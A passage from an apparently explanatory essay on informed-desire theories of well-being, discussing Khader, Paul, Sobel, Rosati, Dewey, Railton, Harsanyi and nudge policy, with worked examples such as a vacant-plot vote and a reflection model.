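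The philosopher Serene Khader warned in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against treating such people as if they could not think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may know that she is hungry, and may have decided that keeping her husband's goodwill matters more to her than a bigger meal. If an aid worker discounts her preference because she is oppressed, he insults her and may misjudge her situation. She prefers the best of a bad set of options, and we would learn more by asking what she would choose if she had better ones.

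This reply works best for people who would change their minds if they had better options. Others would not, and we cannot tell from the choice alone whether a woman who stays in a strict religious community has adjusted to it or would have chosen it whatever her circumstances. Khader still took some worries about adaptation seriously, and proposed looking for preferences that conflict with basic flourishing and that people would probably give up under better conditions. But someone who defines "good" as what people desire cannot use "basic flourishing" without first explaining it in terms of desire.

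### Experiences that people cannot assess beforehand

The women in Nussbaum's example could learn about clean water from other people. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that no one can learn in this way what some experiences are like. Her main example is having a first child, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. According to the standard theory of rational choice, a person should estimate how much each outcome would be worth to her and how likely it is.
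2. For many personal choices, what an outcome is worth to her depends on what living through it would be like.
3. She cannot know what it would be like to have a child of her own until she has one.
4. Having the child may also change what she cares about, so her present preferences are a poor guide to how she would value it.
5. She therefore cannot make the estimate, and cannot use the standard theory to choose on the basis of what parenthood would be like for her.

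The argument applies only where its second step holds. A person can know that being eaten by a shark would be bad without experiencing it, and a couple might want children for reasons that have little to do with how parenthood feels. Where the argument does apply, it is also a problem for Sidgwick's formula, because a person cannot adequately imagine consequences of a kind she has never experienced.

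One reply, which Pettigrew calls the fine-graining response, treats the unknown value as one more thing to be uncertain about. Suppose a woman thinks being a parent would be worth either 10 or −6 to her. From what she knows of parents like herself, she puts the chance of the better result at 70 percent. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−6) = 5.2, so if staying childless is worth 3, she should have the child. She can calculate this without knowing what parenthood is like, just as someone can insure her house without knowing what a fire is like.

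Paul answered that choosing this way is inauthentic, because the woman would be settling a very personal question with statistics about strangers. She suggested that people instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Some people may well prefer to choose that way, but it is hard to see why they should ignore the statistics when the decision will also affect a child. The calculation's weakness is instead that the 10 and the −6 measure what parenthood would be worth to the woman after it had changed her. If she judged it by her present values, both numbers might be lower, so she still has to decide which values to use.

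### Whether one mind could compare the lives

Paul's argument is about what real people can know. Defenders of the informed-desire view can reply that it does not matter to their view, because they appeal to an imaginary self who knows what every available life is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the idea of such a self is unworkable.

If descriptions cannot convey what a life is like, the informed self has to live it. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But some experiences depend on not having had others. Sobel's example, which he repeats in his 2009 article, is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses cannot find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Alternatively, she might forget each life before starting the next. Every first kiss is then still a first, but she cannot compare the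 lives until she recovers her memories. She may then judge a life quite differently than she did while living it, and it is unclear which judgment to trust.

The legal scholar and philosopher Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. Choosing between peach and licorice ice cream doesn't change one's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, one already has to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

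Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Ordinary life also offers some evidence against Rosati, since a man who has recovered from a long depression can remember how worthless everything seemed without finding it worthless now. His memory may have faded, but it is often good enough for him to know which condition he prefers. In *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's argument, Gwern reports that Anton Tupa went further and denied that judging a life requires knowing what it is like from the inside. According to the same discussion, Stephen Campbell argued that a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as when we compare flavours of ice cream.

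Norlin also points out that Rosati's argument affects only theories that require a person to know everything about her options. It would not affect a theory that required her to know only what she is capable of knowing. Such a theory would still correct Lonnie's mistake about milk, but it would offer little basis for judging lives that a person is incapable of appreciating, including some of the lives that a contented pig has missed.

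Even if the informed self is possible, the real person may not care what that self wants. Rosati's example is a woman who points out her friends' faults freely because she lacks empathy. Her informed self, who acts as her adviser, needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. The adviser may then want her to be more tactful, but the woman has no more reason to care than a person who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. An adviser can therefore appeal to Giang's wish to be a little less serious, but has no such wish to appeal to in a woman who doesn't want to be kinder.

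Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts the objection about incompatible experiences against Railton's theory as usually stated, but thinks one version of the theory can avoid it. He adds that your informed self might undergo a religious conversion, which the facts permit but do not require, and then want you to convert too. It would be unreasonable to convert merely because your informed self knows more. Railton could exclude such advice by requiring your informed self to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is supposed to define.

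Sobel also worried that an adviser who had lived far better lives might think the real person so limited that she would be better off dead. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay about such theories, suggests that loss aversion would distort this adviser's judgment. People feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, so a return to ordinary life would seem terrible to her. If she instead considered how the real person would react to each improvement, she would see large gains. The same commenter rejects the idea that an informed self should adopt the desires of everyone she might become. An addicted version of the commenter would think heroin an excellent idea, but the commenter does not regard this as a reason to take it. Like Sidgwick, the commenter favors the present self, which has the same drawback if the present self has the worse values.

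Despite his objection, Sobel wrote in 2009 that he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available.

### How the facts are presented, and in what order

J. David Velleman criticised the informed-desire view on different grounds in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). Brandt wanted people to respond to a vivid presentation of the facts, but the same facts can be presented vividly in many ways, and people respond differently to different presentations. A surgeon can tell a patient that nine in ten people survive an operation or that one in ten dies. A film about a soldier's life may make a boy want to enlist, while an equally accurate novel puts him off. If there is no one correct presentation, there may be no one thing that a person would want with full information.

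Sobel's idea of a perfect forecast helps here because it requires a presentation to convey accurately what the experience would be like. That rules out background music in the film if there would be none in the trenches. But some facts that matter to people are not about their own experiences. The boy may care how many civilians the army has killed, and he could learn this from a statistic, a list of names or a series of photographs. None of these reproduces what being a soldier would be like for him, so we can't use the perfect forecast to choose among them.

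The order in which a person learns the facts may matter too. Someone who lives in luxury and then in a monastery may find the monastery bleak, while someone who starts in the monastery may find the luxury vulgar. Ice cream testers can correct for such effects by varying the order and averaging the results. But ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each order might produce a different adviser. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggested letting these advisers settle their differences in a kind of parliament. Another asked why voting should be acceptable within one person when it is not accepted as a final way of weighing one person's good against another's.

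Railton's long series of small predictions leads to a single A-plus only if their order makes no difference, but Railton had another reason to expect a definite answer, one that doesn't depend on order. Beliefs and desires tend to vary together. People who want very different careers or ways of life usually hold very different beliefs, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. If full information fixed everything A-plus believed, it might therefore fix most of what A-plus wanted, regardless of the order in which A-plus had acquired that information.

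The correlation is real, but it may arise partly because desires lead people to acquire knowledge. A doctor, for example, knows more than other people about disease because she wanted to be a doctor. Doctors with nearly the same medical knowledge also still disagree about whether to work in a village or a city. Railton calls his assumption about A-plus's beliefs another "big 'if'", and adds that the beliefs would be definite at least "given a choice of language". That qualification leaves room for Velleman's objection, because the language a person uses to think about a fact is part of how the fact is presented to her.

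Perhaps the theory does not need an answer in every case. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares a person's good to baldness, which is a usable idea even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If some of a person's possible informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, we can say that neither life is better for her without saying that they are exactly equal. If they were equal, adding $100 to one would make it better, but $100 is very unlikely to settle the choice for a woman who cannot decide between being a parent and staying childless.

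On this proposal, clear fluids are still better for Lonnie than milk, because his informed selves would presumably agree about his dehydration regardless of the order in which they learned about it. They are much less likely to agree about whether he should have children or enter a monastery, and if they disagree, the informed-desire view leaves the choice to him.

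## Testing desires by acting on them

A woman whose possible informed selves disagree about whether she should enter a monastery still has to decide. If she asks whether she ought to want to enter, she can learn from the definition only that she does want to, and if she stopped wanting to, entering would stop being good for her. Moore objected that this makes the definition useless as advice. His objection applies equally to the claim that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, so giving up the claim about the word "good" does not avoid it.

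In *The Construction of Good*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1929) pressed the objection, although he agreed that value depends on desire and enjoyment. He rejected the view that whatever people happen to like is valuable just because they like it. Supporters of this view say that people should cultivate some tastes and not others, since nobody thinks a person should keep liking something merely because she once liked it. But Dewey argued that if liking is what makes things valuable, one liking is as good as another and there is no reason to cultivate any of them, which leaves desire "without guidance". At the end of the chapter he criticises theories that identify values with the objects of any interest, as Perry's did.

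Dewey overstates the problem, because a person can criticise one desire by looking at their other desires. The man at the party can weigh his wish for a drink against his wishes for Saturday and conclude that he should stop. But he has to know at midnight how strongly he will want a clear head in the morning. The actual-desire view defines how to score the two outcomes but includes no method for finding out the scores. The informed-desire view relies on an adviser he cannot meet. Dewey tried to supply a procedure that a real person can follow, which both views lack.

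### Treating a desire as a prediction

Dewey separated liking a thing from judging it good. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream cone is not judging anything, and a child who says "I like ice cream" is only reporting a liking. McDonald explains in *Dewey's Theory of Values* that Dewey used "prizing" for the personal side of valuing, including its emotions, and "appraisal" for rating things. Appraisal begins when someone asks whether to keep prizing what she prizes.

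Dewey compared "desired" and "desirable" with "eaten" and "edible". Saying that something has been eaten reports an event, while calling it edible makes a claim about what would happen to people who ate it, which nobody can responsibly make without knowing how it affects the body. Similarly, Dewey thought that to call something desirable is to predict that it will go on serving us well. He agreed with Moore that "desirable" means more than "desired", but thought people could check the additional claim by experience. His comparison makes this look easier than it is, because everyone agrees that edible food must not poison people, but people disagree about what a desirable life must be like.

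The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his method with a woman who cannot digest lactose, the sugar in milk. We can divide her case into six steps:

1. She eats ice cream out of habit and enjoys it.
2. She keeps getting stomach aches, so she cannot simply carry on as before.
3. She discovers that the ice cream is causing the aches, and considers what else she could do and what would follow.
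4. She forms a new aim, to eat lactose-free ice cream.
5. She buys some and eats it.
6. She appraises the new aim in light of the results, and either keeps it or thinks again.

Dewey kept the word "desire" for the kind of aim she forms in the fourth step, so a desire in his sense is closer to a plan than to a craving. Each plan she considers includes predictions that could turn out to be false:

| Plan | What she predicts | What would count against it |
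|---|---|---|
| Give up ice cream | No aches, and she soon stops missing it | She still longs for it months later |
| Take a pill and eat ordinary ice cream | No aches and the usual taste, in return for some bother | Side effects, or an ache anyway |
| Eat lactose-free ice cream | No aches and a taste that is just as good | A disappointing taste, or an ache anyway |

Her judgment that lactose-free ice cream is best roughly amounts to "try it, you'll like it". She confirms it if she tries the ice cream and values the results as she predicted. If she still gets an ache, she may have misunderstood the problem, not just chosen the wrong remedy, much as a doctor might reconsider a diagnosis when a treatment fails. Even if the ice cream works, her judgment is provisional, because her circumstances may change and there may be something better she hasn't tried. Dewey went too far when he wrote that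 enjoyments reached through this kind of understanding are "not repented of", since careful people also have regrets, though presumably fewer.

Dewey's view is close to the informed-desire view, but he did not define the good as whatever a person would want at the end of all inquiry. He thought inquiry had no end, because circumstances change and people keep imagining new ways to live. He also pointed out that learning is part of what makes life good, but someone who already knew everything would have no wish to learn.

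### Whether the method changes what people want

Dewey held that thinking about means can also change a person's ends. The ice cream example is a weak illustration of this, because a critic could say, and be nearly right, that the woman always wanted a pleasant taste and no stomach ache and has only found a better means to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man shopping for a suit, who usually cares more about durability and price than about style. He needs this suit for job interviews, and he does not know how much style matters to him for that purpose until he has compared actual suits and thought about how he will use them. At first he may want style only to impress employers. If he comes to enjoy it for its own sake, he has acquired an intrinsic desire by thinking about an instrumental one.

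Dewey drew the stronger conclusion that no end has a value apart from the means to it. He referred to Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, people discover how delicious the pork is, and they start burning down houses to get more. Dewey thought that if roast pork had a value of its own, burning down houses for it would not be absurd. His former pupil Brand Blanshard (1961) replied in *Instrumentalism* with an example from his summers in Vermont. The view from the top of Burke Mountain is equally good whether he climbs up or a friend drives him. Because its value stays the same, he can weigh it against the effort of the climb. Blanshard is right. The people in Lamb's story go wrong by ignoring the loss of the houses, and they could correct that mistake while still thinking roast pork delicious.

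It is also unclear how a judgment about what is best becomes a liking. The woman may conclude that she should eat the lactose-free kind but still crave the other. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, argues that Dewey never adequately explained how the results of inquiry connect with the immediate feelings that prompt it. Eames thinks the rest of Dewey's philosophy contains an answer, since the same continuous organism does both the thinking and the feeling. That makes it possible for thought to change a liking, but doesn't explain when it will. Research on wanting without liking suggests that sometimes it won't.

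### The missing standard

The woman's test works only because she already dislikes stomach aches, and she did not learn from the test that they are bad. The usual objection to Dewey is that his method presupposes some standard for calling results satisfactory. That standard is either an ultimate good, whose existence he denied, or the person's existing desires, in which case the method only shows her how to satisfy them.

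Dewey accepted that every deliberation takes some likings for granted, but he denied that any liking is permanently exempt from appraisal. While choosing a dessert, the woman takes her dislike of aches for granted. At a friend's birthday party, she may wonder whether she minds them too much, and test this by having a slice of ice cream cake. Similarly, we can check any clock against others, but not all of them at once. This answers the objection as long as some of a person's likings are independent of the one she is testing. Sidgwick's contented pig is a harder case, because if one way of life has shaped everything he likes, each liking will pass when he tests it against the others.

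Dewey held that a good solution ends the conflict that started the inquiry. Blanshard argued that this is no standard at all. Suppose a man wants to stay in bed but feels that he ought to get up. He can end the conflict by getting up, or by giving himself a holiday and going back to sleep. If any way of ending it will do, Dewey has not given him a test, but if he must end it in the right way, he needs to know already which way is right.

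Dewey can answer this example, because he asked people to consider the wider consequences of what they do, and a man who oversleeps may soon have a new problem. Blanshard's other examples are more troubling. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard was torn between his studies and his wish to marry Regine Olsen, and he broke off the engagement while still in love with her. Blanshard suggests that we might never have heard of Kierkegaard if he had married her and become a contented professor. His unhappiness may have been good for his readers, but it is much less clear that it was good for him. Blanshard also quotes Adolf Hitler's account of how becoming an antisemite ended a long inner struggle. His antisemitism gave him the unity and energy that Dewey associated with a successful solution.

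Dewey could reply that Hitler's solution was a disaster for other people. He held that satisfaction must take into account other people's desires and the long run, and that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. Foresight and sympathy are psychological facts, so naturalists can use them. But trying things and seeing whether one likes the results does not by itself favour sympathetic judges over callous ones. A sadist who expects to enjoy hurting someone, and does, has confirmed his prediction. Dewey's method can help a person find out what suits her, but it needs an additional principle, much like Perry's harmony of interests, before she can use it to decide how to treat anyone else.

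### How results reshape wants without anyone noticing

Dewey's method requires people to think, but results can also change people's wants without any thought. People try things, and they tend to keep the wants that lead to satisfactory results and lose the others. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. By "interests" he means objective interests, which the person may know nothing about.

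He illustrates it by continuing the story of Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk. Lonnie drinks the milk and soon feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he notices a sign for 7-Up, a clear lemon-lime soda, in a shop window and drinks two lukewarm bottles. His mood improves within a few hours. He has a few more bottles that night and feels much better in the morning. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up, or for a local lime soda if he can't find any. After several such trips, he has lost his taste for milk and wants clear drinks whenever he feels this way.

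For example, suppose Lonnie's craving for milk starts at strength 8 and drops by 2 with each bad experience, while his liking for clear soda starts at 3 and rises by 1 with each good experience. After two illnesses in which he tries both, his craving for milk is at 4 and his liking for soda is at 5, so he now reaches for the soda first. He has not learned that he was dehydrated, and he may believe there is something special about 7-Up.

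Railton believes in the mechanism because people depend more on wants than on instincts. If humans had been no more likely to feel good when they met their basic needs than when they did not, the species would probably have died out. He admits that this argument has only a "breezy plausibility", like the argument that human eyes must be able to detect things the size of a predator. His argument supports the claim that people learn to want food and company, but gives much less support to the claim that they learn which career suits them, though Railton gives the example of a student who plans to be a mathematician, takes courses in mathematics and philosophy, and finds that he prefers philosophy.

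In another of his examples, a worker whose firm promotes him to management becomes less inclined to respond to employees' grievances than he used to think managers should be. His wants now fit his new role, but he may simply have adapted to it, like Elster's fox, without discovering anything about what is good for him. This raises a doubt about testing desires by acting on them, because an observer can't always tell whether someone has learned what suits him or just got used to what he has.

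Railton says that people often live out their lives without recognising some of their most fundamental interests, so he doesn't claim that the mechanism is reliable. People can learn from others' experience through their culture, which helps because nobody has time to try everything, but a culture can also teach people to want things that are bad for them. Railton still cautiously predicts from the mechanism that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, that they will get better at it with experience, and that they will agree most about matters in which human beings are most alike.

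### When trying things should work

Both Dewey's method and Railton's mechanism depend on feedback, so they should work best when results come quickly, the choice comes up often, the person can tell what caused the result, and she can reverse the choice if she dislikes the result. Ice cream meets all these conditions. Suppose the woman gets a stomach ache on one day in ten for unrelated reasons. If she eats ice cream once and gets an ache, there was a one-in-ten chance she would have had one that day anyway. If she eats it on four separate days and gets an ache each time, the chance of unrelated aches on all four days is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

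Learning from the results of acting on a desire is much harder when the harm is delayed. A smoker enjoys each cigarette at once and may develop cancer decades later, so for years his experience reinforces his desire to smoke. Railton mentions that people go on eating more sugar even in societies where people know it is bad for them. They taste the sweetness immediately, but the harm builds up slowly and has other causes as well. In such cases Railton's mechanism may strengthen the wrong desire, and people have to rely on what researchers have learned from studying many people.

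A person also cannot learn much from a choice she makes only once. Someone who changes career, moves to a new city and ends a relationship in the same month may be miserable afterward without knowing which change to blame. She also cannot compare her life with the one she would have had if she had stayed. If she cannot go back, even her satisfaction is weak evidence that she chose well, because people tend to find ways to like what they can no longer change. And when a choice changes what she wants, as having a child may, she judges the result with different desires from the ones she had when she chose. Dewey said that people should treat an ideal of how to live as a hypothesis and test it by living that way, but a person who spends thirty years testing one ideal has much less time left to test another.

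People can sometimes turn a large choice into smaller ones that are easier to learn from. A couple who want to live in a village can rent a cottage there for the winter before they buy a house. The Facebook users who left the site for four weeks ran a trial of this kind, and afterwards they used it less. Such trials have limits. A woman who looks after a niece for a weekend learns something about small children, but little about how she would feel about a child of her own.

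### The value of thinking before acting

When a trial would be slow or irreversible, a person can at least think harder about what she wants before she commits. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under certain conditions she should expect to gain from this reflection. London and Mohseni cite Dewey and his co-author James Tufts, who recommended reflection to people unsure how to reconcile their values, and model it mathematically.

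In the model, a person assigns each option a utility, a number for how much she values it. Her options are vague at first, and she refines one by dividing it into more specific options. Suppose she is thinking of going on holiday, and refines this into going to the mountains and going to the coast. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the utilities she would give these after reflection. Let *q* be the probability, if she went on holiday, that it would be to the mountains. London and Mohseni make two assumptions about her:

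- Her present utility for the holiday equals the average she expects to arrive at after reflection, which is the expected value of *q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂. If she already expected reflection to raise the figure, she should raise it now.
- She thinks there is some chance that *u*₁ and *u*₂ will turn out to be different.

Suppose she is sure that reflection would give one destination a utility of 8 and the other a utility of 2, but has no idea which is which, and that *q* is ½. If she books a trip without thinking, her expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5. If she thinks first, she can pick the better destination and get 8. The proof generalises this example. The larger of two different numbers is greater than any average that gives some weight to both, so choosing after reflection has a higher expected utility than acting at once. The theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 result that free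 information about the world never lowers a rational person's expected utility.

Reflection may also remove a conflict between two values. Someone who has to give a friend bad news may think she must choose between honesty and kindness. If she divides "tell him" into "tell him by text message" and "tell him in person and stay for the evening", the second may be both more honest and kinder than saying nothing. London and Mohseni show only that this can happen. Reflection can also help two people. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind.

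The theorem assumes that reflection is free. London and Mohseni also consider the case where every refinement has the same cost and each gains less than the one before. The person should then continue for as long as the next gain is at least as large as the cost. If successive refinements would gain 3, 1 and 0.4, and each costs 0.5, she should make two of them, for a net gain of 3 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If each costs 4, she should act at once. The theorem is therefore better advice for major decisions, such as buying a house, than for minor ones, such as ordering a sandwich. In practice, she also has to guess the gain from each refinement before making it.

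A bigger limitation is that the theorem is about what she should expect, judging by her own beliefs. London and Mohseni treat the utilities she arrives at after reflection as the right ones to act on. If reflection leads her to give the mountains an 8 when she would be bored there, she was still right to expect a gain, but she will not get one. They also set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, and consider only reflection that makes her existing commitments more precise. It would take experiments to find out whether reflection brings people closer to what they will be glad to have.

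### Experiments on reflection

Thinking about a choice can make it worse. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had students evaluate five posters and choose one to take home. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, including photographs of cats with funny captions (Mind Hacks, *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions*, 2013). Half the students first explained why they liked or disliked each poster. For comparison, the others explained why they had chosen their degree subject.

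The students who had not analysed the posters gave the paintings about 7 out of 9 on average and the humorous posters about 4, and 95% of them took home a painting. Those who had analysed their reasons were more likely to take a humorous poster. When the researchers contacted the students three weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons settle on features that are easy to put into words. For example, it is easier to say why a caption is funny than why one likes Monet's water lilies. On this account, the students chose according to those reasons, and their original feelings later returned. The change in their choices is weak evidence for this explanation by itself, because when 95% of people would otherwise choose a painting, almost anything that disturbs their judgment will lead more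 of them to choose something else. The lower satisfaction is better evidence, because it suggests that the students had chosen worse by their own later standards.

An earlier study, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), found something similar. Among 49 students who rated strawberry jams, those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. The result was similar for 243 students choosing college courses. But it isn't clear that a student makes a mistake by liking a jam that experts dislike, so the posters are a better test for a theory that bases a person's good on that person's own desires. The two studies also aren't independent confirmation of each other, because Wilson and Jonathan Schooler worked on both.

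These results count against one kind of reflection, explaining a taste. Dewey asked for a different kind, considering what would follow from a choice, and nobody asked the students to imagine looking at the cat poster every morning for three weeks. A person choosing a poster might do best to hang each one for a few days and notice which she tires of.

People can also reflect on their choices by checking them against rules they accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices broke rules they had endorsed. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts and let them reconsider, many participants changed their choices to fit the rules.

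This suggests that they regarded their first choices as mistakes, although some may have changed them because they thought the researchers wanted them to. This test measures agreement with a rule rather than satisfaction with a result, which the poster study measured. The rules also concern only whether preferences are consistent. A man who prefers a third drink to a second, a second to a first, and a third to a first breaks no such rule, but he may still wish the next morning that he had stopped.

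## Using preferences to choose for many people

A man who wrongly decides he wants a third drink gets the hangover himself. Officials, economists and the owners of large websites also act on what people seem to want, but they choose for thousands or millions of others. They mostly infer what those people want from their behaviour, and when wants conflict, they have to decide how much each one counts.

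### Harsanyi's rule

Harsanyi proposed a rule for choosing for many people in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). As a utilitarian, he judged policies by how much good they do for everyone taken together. He measured each person's good by that person's own preferences, a principle he called preference autonomy.

Harsanyi applied the informed-desire view to public decisions. He counted only people's "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. Their "manifest" preferences, the ones that show in their behaviour, may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a passing emotion. He measured how strongly people want things by the risks they will take to get them. If a man has risked his life to escape a government that barred him from university, he evidently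 wants an education very much, and Harsanyi thought society should give high priority to helping him get one.

He then excluded true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality "has no claim for a hearing".

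### Three residents and a vacant plot

Suppose a town can build one thing on a vacant plot, and only three people live nearby. Ann and Ben want allotments for growing vegetables, because they don't know that the soil contains lead. Cal wants a floodlit sports court. He would play there now and then, but his main reason is that he hates Ann and knows the lights would keep her awake. The third option is a playground, which all three would like to some extent. For each option, the table shows the strengths of Ann's, Ben's and Cal's preferences, in that order, and their sum.

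| Preferences counted | Allotments | Sports court | Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 8 + 6 + 0 = **14** | 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 |
| Informed | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 4 + 8 = **12** | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 |
| Informed, without malice | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 4 + 1 = **10** |

The allotments win on raw preferences. When Ann and Ben learn about the lead, they lose interest in them, and the court wins. Cal's score stays at 8 because he has made no mistake about the lights. Harsanyi would remove the 6 points that come from malice and keep the 2 that come from wanting to play, so the town would build the playground.

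These sums assume that a strength of 4 means the same for Ben as for Cal, which Perry thought nobody could establish. Harsanyi thought we could make such comparisons, though often on poor information. Perry's inclusiveness standard would not settle the choice either, because no option satisfies all the interests that another does plus some others.

Correcting preferences for ignorance adds only facts, but excluding malicious ones adds a moral standard. Cal knows everything relevant and still wants Ann to lose sleep, so his own desires give the town no reason to ignore him. In Harsanyi's defence, his rule needed a moral premise from the start. Ann might prefer the town to count only her wishes, and no fact about what people desire establishes that it should count everyone's. If the town counts Cal's preferences out of goodwill, it is at least consistent to leave out those that goodwill would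 not support. But then the rule depends on goodwill as well as desire, so someone who accepts only that the good is what people desire has no reason to adopt it.

Harsanyi noted that J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, disagreed with excluding such preferences. One could instead count Cal's malice and rely on the harm to Ann to outweigh it. If the lights made the court worth −3 to her, its informed total would fall to 9 and the playground would win without any exclusion. But if two more neighbours hated Ann as much as Cal does, their malice would add 12 points and the court would win again. A rule that lets people harm someone if enough of them want to is hard to accept, and this is the best reason for Harsanyi's exclusion.

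Deciding which preferences to exclude is often difficult. A woman who wants her neighbour punished for cheating on his taxes may resent him, care about fairness, or probably both. Harsanyi noted that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests but gave no clear criterion. Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

Kind preferences also complicate the totals. Suppose Ben's preference for the playground were stronger by 3 only because Ann would enjoy it. Her enjoyment would then count in both her score and his, and people with many friends would have more influence than people with few. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* raises this objection and argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences should have led him to go further and use happiness. The town could ignore all preferences about other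 people, but that would exclude most of what parents want from a playground.

### Preferences as evidence

Harsanyi returned to informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), where he conceded that nobody can observe them directly and called them "theoretical constructs". Sometimes we can work them out easily. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that would do nothing for it. Ron wants to get well, so he would presumably ask for the right medicine if he knew the medical facts.

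Choosing for many people is harder when people with the same information want different things. Most patients in severe pain want strong painkillers, but Harsanyi mentions that Sigmund Freud refused them in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. A doctor who relied on what most patients want would have been wrong about Freud. Officials have little choice but to rely on such generalisations, because they cannot talk to everyone their decisions affect.

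Economists often use cost-benefit analysis, which measures the benefit of a policy by how much people would pay for it. But a rich person can pay more for a policy than a poor person who wants it more, and what people would pay also reflects their mistakes. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, add that people's preferences are not always about their own interests. They conclude that well-being is not the same as getting what one prefers.

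Some philosophers resist that conclusion. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* maintains that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Hausman and McPherson instead treat preferences as evidence of welfare. When people are thinking of their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them, their preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them. An economist can then use preferences without choosing a theory of well-being. If most commuters would pay more for a faster train, a hedonist and a desire theorist can agree that the train would probably benefit them.

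The evidential view also handles the vacant plot fairly well. Ann and Ben's wish for allotments is poor evidence of what would benefit them, because they don't know about the lead. Cal's wish for the court is also poor evidence of his own benefit, because it is mostly about Ann. The town can therefore discount both wishes without a special rule against malice. But if knowing that Ann was awake would make Cal much happier, a hedonist would have to say that the court benefits him, and the town would again need a moral reason to ignore that benefit.

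Hersch, in *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?*, questions whether officials who take no position on what well-being is can use people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them. The officials need to know when people judge their own interests well, and they can't check this without some other way of telling what is good for people. The check is easy for lead poisoning, which is bad under every plausible theory of well-being. It is much harder for people who have adapted to poverty and ask for little, because what such people lack differs from one theory to another.

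### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended policies that "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves people free to choose any of them. Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, and she can't just follow the customers' preferences, because those preferences depend partly on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food to make the customers best off.

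To apply their standard, she has to know what customers would judge best when their choices do not reveal it. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This description is close to Harsanyi's test for true preferences.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that the standard falsely assumes each person is a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. Economists are supposed to remove the shell's influence and find out what the chooser inside wants. But nobody has described how this inner chooser thinks, and it may not exist.

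In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and gave other students a mug and asked what price they would sell it for. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, yet the median value of a mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It seems irrational to value a mug at more than twice as much just because you have already been given it. But the experiment does not show whether the sellers' price was too high or the choosers' too low, or what value a student would give if the way the question was asked had no influence.

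The Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, illustrates the same point. Imagine 100 lottery tickets, of which you will draw one. Eighty-nine of them pay the same whatever you choose. For the other eleven, you can choose a safe version, in which each pays $500,000, or a risky version, in which ten pay $2,500,000 and one pays nothing. Many people choose the safe version if the eighty-nine tickets pay $500,000 each, but the risky version if the eighty-nine pay nothing. According to the standard theory of rational choice, the eighty-nine tickets should make no difference, since your choice doesn't affect them. Under this theory, it is therefore inconsistent to switch versions, but either version is acceptable if you choose it both times.

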